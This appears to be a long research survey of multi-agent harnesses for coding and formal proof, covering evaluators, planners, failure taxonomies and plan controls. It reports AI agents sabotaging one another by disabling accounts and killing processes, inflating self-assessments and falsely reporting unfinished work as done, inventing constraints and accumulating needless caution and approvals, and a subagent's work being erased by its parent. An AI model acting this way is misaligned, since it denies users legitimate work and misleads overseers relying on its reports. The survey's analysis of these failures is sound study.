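Rubber Duck reads code and comments on it, whereas the evaluator in a harness that Anthropic described in March 2026 opens the running application in a browser and tries to use it. The harness also has a planner and a generator that writes the code. For $200, it produced a working program for making video games, while the same model alone produced a broken one for $9. In November, Anthropic reported that a much larger team of 1,000 agents, with less specialised machinery, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours.

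Both cases suggest that newer models can do without much of the structure their predecessors needed, but still benefit from a check from outside the agent that did the work. Neither was a controlled experiment, and the November team started with substantial help from an earlier proof.

### Agreeing on the tests before writing the code

*How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes an older Anthropic harness that passed work between sessions through files: a feature list that marked each item as passing or not, a progress record and a start-up script. Each session began with an empty context window, read the progress record, checked that the application still ran, and built one unfinished feature. The team kept the feature list in JSON because its models overwrote JSON less often than ordinary notes.

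*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) explains how the March harness extended this. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in one would spread to everything built on it. Liu's manager instead wrote the exact code, but its worker was a much weaker model. In the March harness, the planner and generator ran on the same model.

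The generator worked in sprints, taking one feature at a time from the specification. Before each sprint, it wrote a file proposing what to build and how to verify it. The evaluator replied in writing, objecting to weak tests or missing edge cases, and the exchange continued until they agreed. After the build, the evaluator tested the result against the agreed proposal. It also scored the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a low score on any of these failed the sprint.

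The contract for the game maker's level editor had 27 criteria. One required that dragging the mouse across an area fill it with the selected tile. The evaluator found that the tool filled only the start and end points, and traced the fault to a function that did not run properly when the user released the mouse button. Another bug stopped users from reordering animation frames because the server read the word "reorder" in a web address as a frame number. Prabaker and Wilson say that kind of bug passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

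### Why a generator praises its own work

Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test can contradict the praise. He doesn't isolate the cause. The generator's earlier misreadings remain in its history, which may affect its judgment, and it may also have added a button without checking that the button works.

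A separate evaluator doesn't automatically solve the problem, because models tend to grade any model's output leniently. Early versions of the evaluator found real bugs but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. They also tested superficially. Rajasekaran read the logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote the prompt. It took several rounds of this before the grades seemed reasonable to him, but he still found it far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

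The evaluator came to agree with Rajasekaran more often, but he doesn't report how many bugs it missed or how often it objected wrongly. Both figures matter because in Jin and Chen's experiments, the prompts that caught more bugs also rejected more correct code.

A related experiment on web page design shows that some of the improvement came from the written criteria rather than the critique. Rajasekaran gave the generator and the evaluator the same criteria and ran 5 to 15 rounds of feedback. The first page, made before any feedback, was already noticeably better than one made without the criteria. Scores then generally rose, although he regularly preferred a middle version to the last. Writing down the criteria takes very little effort, so it makes sense to try that before adding an evaluator.

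### Twenty-two times the price

Claude Opus 4.5 working alone built the game maker in 20 minutes, while the full harness took six hours. The solo version's game was unplayable because the characters on the screen did not respond to the keyboard. Rajasekaran could play the harness version's game until he reached a wall too high to jump over.

That is a large difference in the most important feature, but it comes from one run of each system, judged by the person who designed the harness. For $200, he could have run the solo agent 22 times. He could also have told it that the game ignored the keyboard, which might have fixed the bug for a few dollars.

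The two systems also built different applications. The planner expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints, including music, shareable links and an AI level designer. So some of the $200 paid for a bigger application rather than a more reliable one. A fairer test would give the solo agent the planner's specification, the browser and the same budget.

### What newer models made unnecessary

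Rajasekaran treats each part of a harness as an assumption about what the model can't do alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to finish its work early when it thought its context window was nearly full, and Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Restarting with an empty window and a hand-over file solved the problem. Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so he dropped the restarts and relied on compaction, even though summaries lose detail. (Prabaker and Wilson date this change to Opus 4.6.)

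He first tried removing many parts of the system at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he switched to removing one at a time. When Opus 4.6 arrived, he removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the whole application after each long build. He kept the planner because the generator built a less ambitious application without it.

He tested the simpler harness by asking it for a music production program that runs in the browser. These are his figures, grouped by type of work.

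| Work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| Three evaluations | 25 minutes | $10.39 |
| Two rounds of repairs | 1 hour 13 minutes | $42.77 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The evaluator's own work accounted for 8% of the bill, or 43% including the repairs made in response to its objections. It found serious gaps. After the first build, users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline, and after the second, the record button still captured no sound. The evaluator couldn't hear, so it couldn't judge the music, which Prabaker and Wilson report was poor.

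The lower total doesn't show that the new harness is cheaper, because the application was different. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost when the generator can't do the task reliably alone. Xiang and colleagues' puzzle results fit that conclusion, since reviews helped GPT-5.5's drafts but not the stronger drafts from Opus 4.7. Rajasekaran gives no measurements for the intermediate versions he tried, so his account is more useful as a method for simplifying a harness than as evidence about which parts other developers need.

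### A thousand agents and sixty statements

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. Formalizing such a proof means writing out every step in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it.

Anthropic published the first complete formalization in September 2026. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built for this kind of work by Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia laboratory, explains that the platform links mathematical statements in one shared tree. If an agent splits theorem A into B and C, other agents can prove B and C at the same time, and A is finished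 when both are. The platform keeps proofs in separate files, so agents rarely edit the same one, and a search function helps them reuse results.

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports on the attempt to do this without Prove2Me.

| | September system | November team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early Fable 5.2 |
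| Coordination | Prove2Me | Git and a Postgres database |
| Human direction | Occasional high-level instructions | None during the run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The agents had 60 statements to prove: the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. The prompt instructed the lead to divide the work and the helpers to expect assignments, but gave no other instructions on how to organize. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, because a shared machine had run out of capacity at about 100 agents. Helpers wrote proofs, checked them in Lean and submitted them to the shared Git repository, where a grader checked them again. Anthropic confined the agents to sandboxes without internet access and monitored their actions automatically.

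The Postgres database held task claims, notes and records of finished work. If two agents try to claim the same task at once, a database can accept one claim and refuse the other almost instantly. Postgres is general-purpose software, but it handles these conflicts well. Cursor's early agents relied on a shared file instead, and often failed to release their locks on it.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. The November team's output would cost about $80,000 at that price, excluding input. The September run used three times as many output tokens, but the November team had a better model, far more agents and a head start. Anthropic supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September agents had already proved. The 59 milestones also served as a high-level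 plan, and choosing milestones is a large part of a manager's job.

The run therefore shows that 1,000 agents can coordinate through ordinary tools once someone has broken the problem into pieces that a computer can check. It's much weaker evidence that Prove2Me has become unnecessary. Running the September model with the new tools, and Fable 5.2 on Prove2Me, would help separate the model's effect from the platform's.

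### What a proof checker settles

A model auditor makes a judgment, and it may approve bad work or reject good work. Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and from results already proved, regardless of which model wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks. This suits a large team because a helper can use another helper's theorem knowing only its statement, without reading the proof or trusting its author. Ordinary code rarely allows that, because a function's name and inputs don't show, for instance, whether getUserProfile returns None for a missing user or raises an error.

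Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof, marked with the word "sorry", or add new axioms, so a grader has to check for both. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that the September proof has no such gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The checker doesn't verify that the statement proved is the intended one. If an agent had stated the theorem only for exponents divisible by four, a case Fermat himself had already settled, Lean would still accept a correct proof. To rule this out, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. A person still has to judge whether Mathlib's version expresses Fermat's claim, but that's easy here because the claim involves only whole numbers, addition and powers.

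The intermediate definitions are harder to judge. A faulty definition deep in the proof couldn't make the final theorem false, because the final statement doesn't depend on it. But it could make a milestone mean something different from its description, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse that result. Many research theorems need specialised definitions in the final statement, where a mistake could change what the agents have proved.

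A valid proof may also be very hard to read. The September version is more than five times the size of Mathlib, and Anthropic doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations written for people.

Most software has no equivalent of Fermat's one-line statement. A developer could prove that the profile page never crashes on a deleted account, but the proof wouldn't settle whether the visitor should see a "not found" page or the home page. In the game maker, the sprint contracts partly served as such a statement, but the generator and evaluator wrote them, so a badly chosen criterion could get through both the agreement and the test.

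### Agents as tools and as peers

The Fermat helpers may have succeeded largely because their tasks had clear inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) concludes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take a defined request and return a defined result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

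Searching for security flaws suits a loosely organized group because one agent's miss doesn't undermine another's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million. But the independent agents had to search each project's core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, the group found roughly 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. The group also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so letting agents cooperate did not remove the need to assign them to particular places.

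Building one product together was harder. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game. Anthropic measured the share of proposed code changes that each team merged, and how much agents worked on each other's files. The second measure is the average share of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by how many lines the agent wrote in each. An agent that never works on a shared file scores zero. An agent that wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

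In the 80-agent teams, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined frequent merging with a lot of shared code. The games were still hard to understand and didn't run at a playable speed, so a high merge rate doesn't show that the product works.

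Naming one agent as chief executive, or assigning roles such as artist and tester, made little difference, so the Fermat team's lead-and-helper hierarchy probably didn't contribute much on its own. The milestones, the proof checker and the newer model probably contributed more.

Agents also don't always share what they know. Anthropic split the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent had favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A programming team runs the same risk when one worker knows why a plan will fail but the others have already agreed to the plan.

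Agents sabotaged each other when given conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to move the same program to a different language each, without telling them about the other copies. With every model tested, agents began disabling each other's accounts or stopping each other's processes. Mythos 5 agents eventually reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A manager who could see all three assignments would have noticed the conflict before any agent started.

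### The same model in every role

Each version of Anthropic's harness used one Opus model for every role, and the Fermat team ran entirely on Fable 5.2. These cases show that a copy of the same model can be a useful auditor if it has a separate context, stricter instructions and a way to test the work. They provide no evidence on whether a model from another company would do better.

The evaluator's access to a browser may matter more in this design than its model family. Xiang and colleagues' reviewers could only read a draft, so their judgment depended on what they already understood, whereas Rajasekaran's evaluator could press a key and see that nothing happened. But the evaluator and generator could still agree on tests based on a shared mistaken assumption, which a different model might be more likely to catch.

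One reason mixing models might help is that agents built on the same model often made identical choices in the August study. In one run, 18 of 30 created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group to each build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects hit similar failures. A mixed team would probably duplicate less work. But these agents also shared their instructions, so giving each one a different brief might also reduce duplication. The Fermat team's task claims address duplication directly.

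Anthropic has combined models elsewhere. Prabaker and Wilson mention planning with Opus 4.6 and executing with Sonnet 4.6 to save money, but give no controlled comparison. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's 2025 description of a research system in which Claude Opus 4 directed Sonnet subagents. The subagents searched for information and condensed it for Opus, so they avoided the conflicts that arise when several agents edit the same code.

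## Invented constraints, loops and managers that see too little

In most of the systems described so far, the manager reads short reports and can't see how its workers arrived at them. Three failures recur: a model treats a guess as a requirement, agents repeat work without making progress, and a manager approves work it knows only from a summary.

A single agent can also invent a constraint, get stuck in a loop or lose track of its own history. Delegation mainly makes these failures harder to notice, because the evidence that would expose them stays in another agent's context. It can also introduce a new failure, where one agent loses track of what another is doing. Nobody knows how often these failures happen with the newest models, since most published counts come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

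### A guess that becomes a requirement

An invented constraint is a requirement, prohibition or obstacle that a model asserts but neither the user nor the code imposes. It usually starts as a reasonable guess. According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), when its instructions don't cover something, Claude has to act on its best guess of what the user wants, and longer jobs contain more of these gaps.

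Suppose a worker investigating the deleted-account bug reports that getUserProfile returns None for a missing user and that several pages call it. The manager guesses that some of those pages rely on None, so it writes "Do not change getUserProfile" in the next brief. A second worker notices that the settings page crashes too, and that one change to the function would fix both pages. But the brief forbids that change, so the worker patches only the profile page. The auditor compares the patch with the plan, confirms that the function is unchanged, and approves. The settings page still crashes, although the worker and the auditor both followed their instructions.

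A single agent could make the same guess, but it might correct it after seeing the settings page. In a brief, the guess looks like something the user wants, and the worker may have no way to check. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a harness for long-running agents in which subagents can't ask the user questions. This stops a subagent from taking over the conversation, but a worker with doubts can only mention them in its report.

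Automatic checks can miss the problem for a similar reason. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, a tool that searches the record of a failed run for ten types of failure. One check flags a model that asserts earlier context or tool results that don't appear in its history. That might catch the manager, whose history contains no rule about getUserProfile, but it wouldn't catch the worker, because the rule is in the worker's history. An auditor would have to compare the brief with the user's original request.

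Direct measurements are rare. Jin and Chen found that an unstated requirement was the main reason for 14% of auditors' false rejections. On the worker's side, Xue and colleagues tested what happens when one agent in a free-form team passes on malicious instructions. The instructions reached other agents 95% of the time, and those agents acted on them 40% of the time. An order to leave a function alone looks much less suspicious, so workers probably obey it more often.

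Invented obstacles can do as much harm as invented rules. Liu's manager that declared a bug already fixed is one example. The developer rulestack describes another in *Your subagent finished — you just could not hear it*. Two review agents seemed unresponsive, so a fallback replaced them, but both had finished and their replies had not reached the parent. For this kind of mistake, Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 suggests a prompt that warns the model that a signal resembling a known failure may have a different cause.

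### Caution that builds up

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists a related symptom, in which agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work. It covers this under the heading "Keep caution from piling up", separately from its advice for developers who want to approve steps as the agent works. An approval rule set by the user is a real constraint, but an agent invents a constraint when it extends that rule to work the user never meant it to cover.

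Caution probably builds up partly through the notes that agents leave for each other. Suppose a worker gets a permission error while resetting a test database and writes down "ask before changing the database". The next worker reads this as a rule, asks before running any test that uses the database, and records that habit too. After a few sessions, nobody can tell which rules came from the user. Anthropic's fixes for Fable 5.2 include deleting lines from the notes and rules that agents carry, which fits this explanation. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the problem occurs.

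Instructions that developers wrote for weaker models can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. These models therefore didn't need most of those instructions, at least on these tests, but this doesn't show that the instructions did any harm. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* recommends having the model read all its instruction files before it starts work and quote any rules that contradict each other.

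Fable 5.2 also sometimes stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout, or ends its turn with a list of remaining work. Anthropic says in its guide that this happens more often at low and medium effort, the settings that make the model think less. The guide also recommends low effort for fast subagents, so a developer who follows it may get workers that are more likely to stop early. A user who sees a list of remaining work can tell the agent to continue, but a manager has to recognize from the worker's report that the job is unfinished.

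### When repetition is a loop

Agents have to repeat some actions, such as running the tests after each edit. Bi and colleagues therefore define a loop by its lack of progress. They take two neighbouring blocks of *k* steps from the run:

*A* = (*n*ₜ₋ₖ, …, *n*ₜ₋₁) and *B* = (*n*ₜ, …, *n*ₜ₊ₖ₋₁)

The run contains a step loop if, for some position *t*, block *B* repeats block *A* in substance with no observable progress. A language model judges this by comparing the purpose, action, reasoning and tool result of each step in *B* with those of the matching step in *A*.

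With *k* = 2, each block might be an edit followed by a test run. If 12 tests fail after the first edit and 7 after the second, the agent is making progress. If the same 12 tests fail with the same messages after a nearly identical edit, it is in a loop. If an agent alternates between two wrong fixes and tests each one, it repeats itself every four steps. A check with *k* = 2 may miss this loop because it compares two different edits.

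Checking every possible pair of blocks takes a lot of computation, because a run of *n* steps has about *n*²/4 pairs, or 3,600 for 120 steps. AgentScope needed only 242 model calls to check one run of that length for all ten failure types, so it must narrow down the candidate pairs first. Even so, the loop check took longer than any other.

A repeated step alone is a poor sign that a run will fail. MAST, Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, includes repeated steps as a type of failure, "step repetition". *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to runs by newer models and found that step repetition was the most common failure for all of them, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But it appeared in 71% of Gemini's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones, so a harness that stopped every run with a repeated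 step would have stopped most of Gemini's successes.

Delegation can hide a loop. Suppose a worker patches the profile page and reports that two tests still fail. The manager asks a second worker to investigate the failures. That worker starts with an empty history, reads the same four files as the first and proposes the same patch, described differently. Neither worker repeated itself, and the manager wrote two different briefs, so a check that looks at one agent at a time may find nothing wrong.

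The trials in which Quesma's manager handed off work six or more times may include loops of this kind, although hard tasks also lead to more hand-offs. Newer models still delegate too much. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 guide lists sessions that start more subagents than the task needs, and Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) is about when to use fewer subagents and move their work back into the main agent's loop.

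Outside benchmarks, most of the evidence comes from incident reports. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. The catalogue shows that these failures happen in practice, but not how often, because it doesn't count successful runs.

### Reviews that never converge

A loop can also form between a writer and an auditor. Suppose a patch stays correct through every revision, but the auditor wrongly rejects it with probability *f* in each round. If the rounds are independent, the auditor accepts the patch after an average of 1/(1 − *f*) reviews. The false-rejection rates that Jin and Chen measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 give an average of 1.4 to 2.6 reviews. At GPT-4o's worst rate, 88%, the average is about eight, and the auditor would reject the patch in all of the first three reviews 68%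 of the time.

Real reviews are probably worse than this, because the rounds aren't independent. An auditor that objects because of an invented constraint is likely to raise the same objection in every round. The exchange then ends only when the writer complies, perhaps by spoiling a correct patch, or when the harness stops it. Two auditors with incompatible requirements can also keep a writer switching between versions, for instance if one requires getUserProfile to raise an error for a missing user and the other requires it to return None.

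A model working alone can get into a similar state by going back and forth in its own reasoning, as Qwen3.8-27B did on one puzzle in the ledger study. Fresh contexts broke that loop, so splitting up the work can fix this problem as well as cause it.

### How little of the work a manager can read

Suppose a manager has a context window of a million tokens and 40 workers. Each worker starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions and takes 60 steps that add 2,000 tokens each, as in the profile-page example, so its full history is 123,000 tokens. Together, the 40 histories total 4.9 million tokens, which is almost five times the manager's window and would be about 25 times a window of 200,000 tokens. If each worker sends a 500-token report instead, the manager reads 20,000 tokens, or 0.4% of the total.

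Anthropic's Fermat team is a more extreme case. Its agents wrote about two billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 2,000 times. No lead agent could have reviewed that much work, but none needed to because Lean checked the proofs.

Without such a checker, the manager depends on what each worker includes in its report. Anthropic sensibly recommends telling Fable 5 to intervene if a subagent goes off track or lacks relevant context. But the manager can do this only if it sees some of the work in progress, and in harnesses such as OpenCode it receives only the final message.

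A manager can also damage work it doesn't know about. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which a subagent added 25 draft posts to a file in a shared project folder. The parent agent then ran "git rebase --skip", a version-control command that can discard uncommitted changes, and erased all 25. A single agent might have made the same mistake, but it would have had its own edits in its history.

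Compaction causes a similar loss inside one agent, because a summary may leave out a constraint that the user really did set. Suppose a user sets ten constraints, and each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving each one. After five compactions, each constraint has a 77% chance of surviving, but the chance that all ten survive is only 8% (0.95⁵⁰). The 95% is an assumption, and good measurements for coding agents are lacking. Instructions that the harness resends in full with every request aren't at risk. MAST also labels this failure "loss of conversation history", which *LumiMAS* (2025) describes as the truncation or overwriting of earlier context.

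### When everything fits and the reviewer still misses it

A larger context window would let a manager read more, but might not help it find more mistakes. Bi and colleagues tested the second problem separately by giving a reviewer, GPT-5.1 (a model from November 2025), records that fit in its window and checking whether it found the mistake. They used 184 failed runs from Who&When, an existing dataset in which people had marked the step that caused each failure. They also used 303 runs in which they had planted a failure. The reviewer also received the correct answer to each task.

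| Failed runs | Whole run at once | Step by step | AgentScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 from automatically generated agent systems | 23.8% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 58 from hand-built agent systems | 3.5% | 20.7% | 22.4% |
| 303 with a planted failure | 2.6% | 1.7% | 29.7% |

The percentages show how often GPT-5.1 identified the exact step. When it read each run in one go, it found 30 of 126 in the first group and only 2 of 58 in the second. Runs in the first group are generally shorter, so this is some evidence that reviews get worse as runs get longer. It's far from conclusive, because the groups also come from different kinds of systems, and a longer run has more wrong steps to choose from.

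In the step-by-step column, GPT-5.1 judged each step in turn with all the earlier steps in its context, and its score on the hand-built systems rose from 2 runs to 12. By the last steps it was reading nearly the same text as before, so lack of space can't explain the earlier score of 2. The model evidently made poor use of a long record when it had to find the fault with a single question.

Asking about each step doesn't reliably fix this, though. On the runs with planted failures, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with it, while DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1% to 18%. AgentScope, which turns each step into a structured summary and then checks for one type of failure at a time, did far better on those runs, but Bi and colleagues had planted the same ten types of failure it looks for. On the hand-built systems, it beat the step-by-step method by one run.

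These scores suggest that sending a manager every transcript would help less than one might expect. It would also be slow, since AgentScope took about 12 minutes to diagnose its longest sampled run, which had 120 steps. The scores don't mean that a manager would misjudge most of its workers' patches, because finding the exact step where a run went wrong is harder than deciding whether a patch works, and a manager can run tests.

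### Reports of work that never happened

An agent's loop normally ends when the model replies with text instead of requesting another tool. If a worker replies "I'll now add the check to views.py" without calling a tool, its run therefore ends before it adds the check. The harness passes that reply to the manager as the worker's result, and the manager may start the next task as if the check were in place.

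Recent models still do this. According to the blogger desty's summary of Anthropic's advice on Fable 5, the model occasionally writes that it will run something and then stops without doing so. The advice also covers invented progress on long runs. Liu's GPT-5-mini workers behaved similarly.

A single agent can make the same false claim, but its history shows that no tool call followed. A manager that gets only the final message has no such record. Brady's Springdrift addresses part of the problem: if a worker reports success after some of its tool calls failed, the harness adds a warning that the result may be unreliable. A worker that called no tools wouldn't trigger this warning, because it would have no failed calls. The harness also records which files a coding worker touched, and an empty list would be a better clue.

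Brady tested Springdrift in one deployment with one user over 23 days and gives no rate for false reports. During that time, the harness handled 714 model timeouts and several crashed subagents without manual intervention, so a long-running manager evidently must handle many workers that fail for ordinary technical reasons.

### Failures that need a second agent

The MAST study by Cemri and colleagues is the usual source on how multi-agent systems fail. The version cited in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* covers more than 200 runs from seven frameworks and divides the failures into 14 types. Poor specification of tasks and roles accounted for 41.8% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 36.9%, and missing or faulty verification for 21.3%. These percentages are shares of the failures, not failure rates, and they come from older models in frameworks such as ChatDev and AutoGen.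 A larger version of the study covers 1,642 runs, according to *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026).

They also overstate how many failures need a second agent. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the misalignment category makes up 32.3% of failures. That includes failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) and drifting away from the task (7.4%), both of which a single agent can do. Ignoring another agent's input makes up only 1.9%. So at least two-fifths of the "inter-agent" failures in that breakdown could have happened to an agent working alone. Some of these figures may be MAST's own and not new measurements.

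The hand-off can go wrong in ways that have no equivalent in a single agent. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a classification of these failures into four types: missing data, references that drift, corrupted information and gaps in capability. In the profile bug, a reference would drift if the manager wrote "the profile function" to mean getUserProfile and the worker took it to mean the function that saves a profile.

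Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, isolated the effect of a second agent more directly. They wrote 652 tasks for 12 open-source projects. Each task asks for two features that are compatible but usually touch the same code. Either one agent built both features, or two agents built one each in separate copies of the project and could message each other at any time. The benchmark then merged the pair's code and ran the tests for both features. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent.

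Performance fell further with more agents. On a subset of 46 tasks, two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, and every feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent result would imply a decline to 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual drop was steeper, which suggests that the agents increasingly interfered with each other.

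Exchanging messages made no significant difference to the agents' success, though they spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. It did reduce merge conflicts for most models. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. Agreeing on who edits which lines is evidently easier than agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code would pass to each other, and the merged program failed.

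To find out why, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent announces where it will add a set of filters. The other carries on as if that code won't exist. |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and later reports it finished. The merged code doesn't contain it. |
| Communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach the other prefers and gets no answer. |

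With 50 runs, the 42% figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the order of the causes is uncertain. But the sample is probably large enough to find the main kinds of failure. In a separate set of 3,211 failed multi-agent runs, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that 50 runs revealed all the broad categories but only about 81% of the detailed ones.

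Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes the expectation failures worse. Companies train models to be wary of claims they can't check, which is reasonable when a user might mislead them. But an agent working in its own copy of a project can't check whether its partner has added a function, so it may carry on as if the function didn't exist. The agents' behaviour is mixed evidence for this hypothesis, because in the commitment failures the partner believed a false claim.

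CooperBench is a hard test for teams because it deliberately gives overlapping work to peer agents. A manager could assign both features to one worker, or have one finished before the other begins. The benchmark's models also date from 2025. But *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, November 2026) showed that coordination was still a problem, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The study simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four of its environments, results were worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Agents stalled as teams grew, and some made unsupported claims about what other people wanted, much like a manager that invents a constraint. For the food orders, making agents read their messages before they could order fixed more of the failed cases than simply rerunning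 them, so at least some of the failures came from information the agents had received but not read.

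## Plan-first work and iteration limits

A harness can make an agent write a plan before it edits code, stop it after a fixed amount of work, and require more than the agent's own report before treating the work as finished. Most current coding agents have at least one of these controls. In experiments, a sound plan raises success rates, and a harness that enforces the plan's structure can raise them further. However, a poor plan can do more harm than having no plan. Support for limits and approval steps comes mostly from experience.

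### A plan that someone can check

*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on large software systems, distinguishes two planning failures. In a flawed plan, the approach can't satisfy the requirement. With an abandoned plan, the agent states a reasonable approach and then departs from it without justification. A plan guards against both only if it is specific enough for someone to compare with the user's request and, later, with the patch. For the deleted-account bug, it might look like this:

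| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Cause | getUserProfile returns None for a deleted account, and the profile and settings pages both read a name from the result |
| Files | views.py, settings.py and their tests |
| Changes | Both pages return "not found" when the result is None |
| Exclusions | From the user: none. Proposed by the planner: leave getUserProfile unchanged, because other pages may rely on None |
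| Acceptance tests | Both pages return "not found" for a deleted account, and all existing tests pass |
| Stop and report | A third page turns out to have the same fault |

A program can check that the patch changes only the listed files and passes the tests. A person, or at least a model that has read the original request, has to judge the exclusions. Labelling the rule about getUserProfile as the planner's own guess lets the reviewer remove it before a worker mistakes it for an instruction.

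This is less detailed than the decision-complete plans that Jiang and colleagues used, which specified every tool call. It is closer to the contracts that *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes for coding agents at MewDesign, the authors' company. Each contract lists what the agent may and may not change, what evidence proves success, and when the agent must stop.

### Who approves the plan

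The coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral all have a read-only plan mode, according to Barbaste and colleagues. In Gemini CLI, the model can use only read-only tools until the user approves its plan. Mistral Vibe lets the model write only to a plan file in a dedicated folder, and requires a review step before switching to a mode that can edit code. Codex offers planning as a preset that also changes the model's reasoning effort and instructions.

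A second model can give the approval. GitHub's Rubber Duck criticizes plans, but the main agent may ignore the criticism. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) distinguishes such advisory reviews from effective gates, where a rejection prevents the next step. Codex has such a gate for individual commands. When a command would normally need the user's approval, a separate model session called Guardian checks it against a written policy, and a timeout or garbled answer counts as a refusal.

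The plan is approved before the work starts. Once the agent can edit again, the plan is usually just text in its context, and the harness doesn't make the agent follow it.

### Agents that drift from their own plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often agents depart from their own plans. They had each model choose a type of plan and write one, then gave that plan to an ordinary agent loop running the same model. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. On SWE-bench Verified, only 12% to 25% of runs passed this check. Agents followed longer plans less often. With Gemma-4-26B, they followed 13% of plans with four or five steps, compared with 4% of those with six or seven.

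These figures may overstate how often the agents skip steps, because one skipped step fails the whole run. An agent with an independent 75% chance of following each of five steps would pass only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). The check is also rough. On a sample of household tasks, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35.

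The more useful result concerns what happened when the harness controlled the steps. Oota and colleagues built four executors, one for each type of plan:

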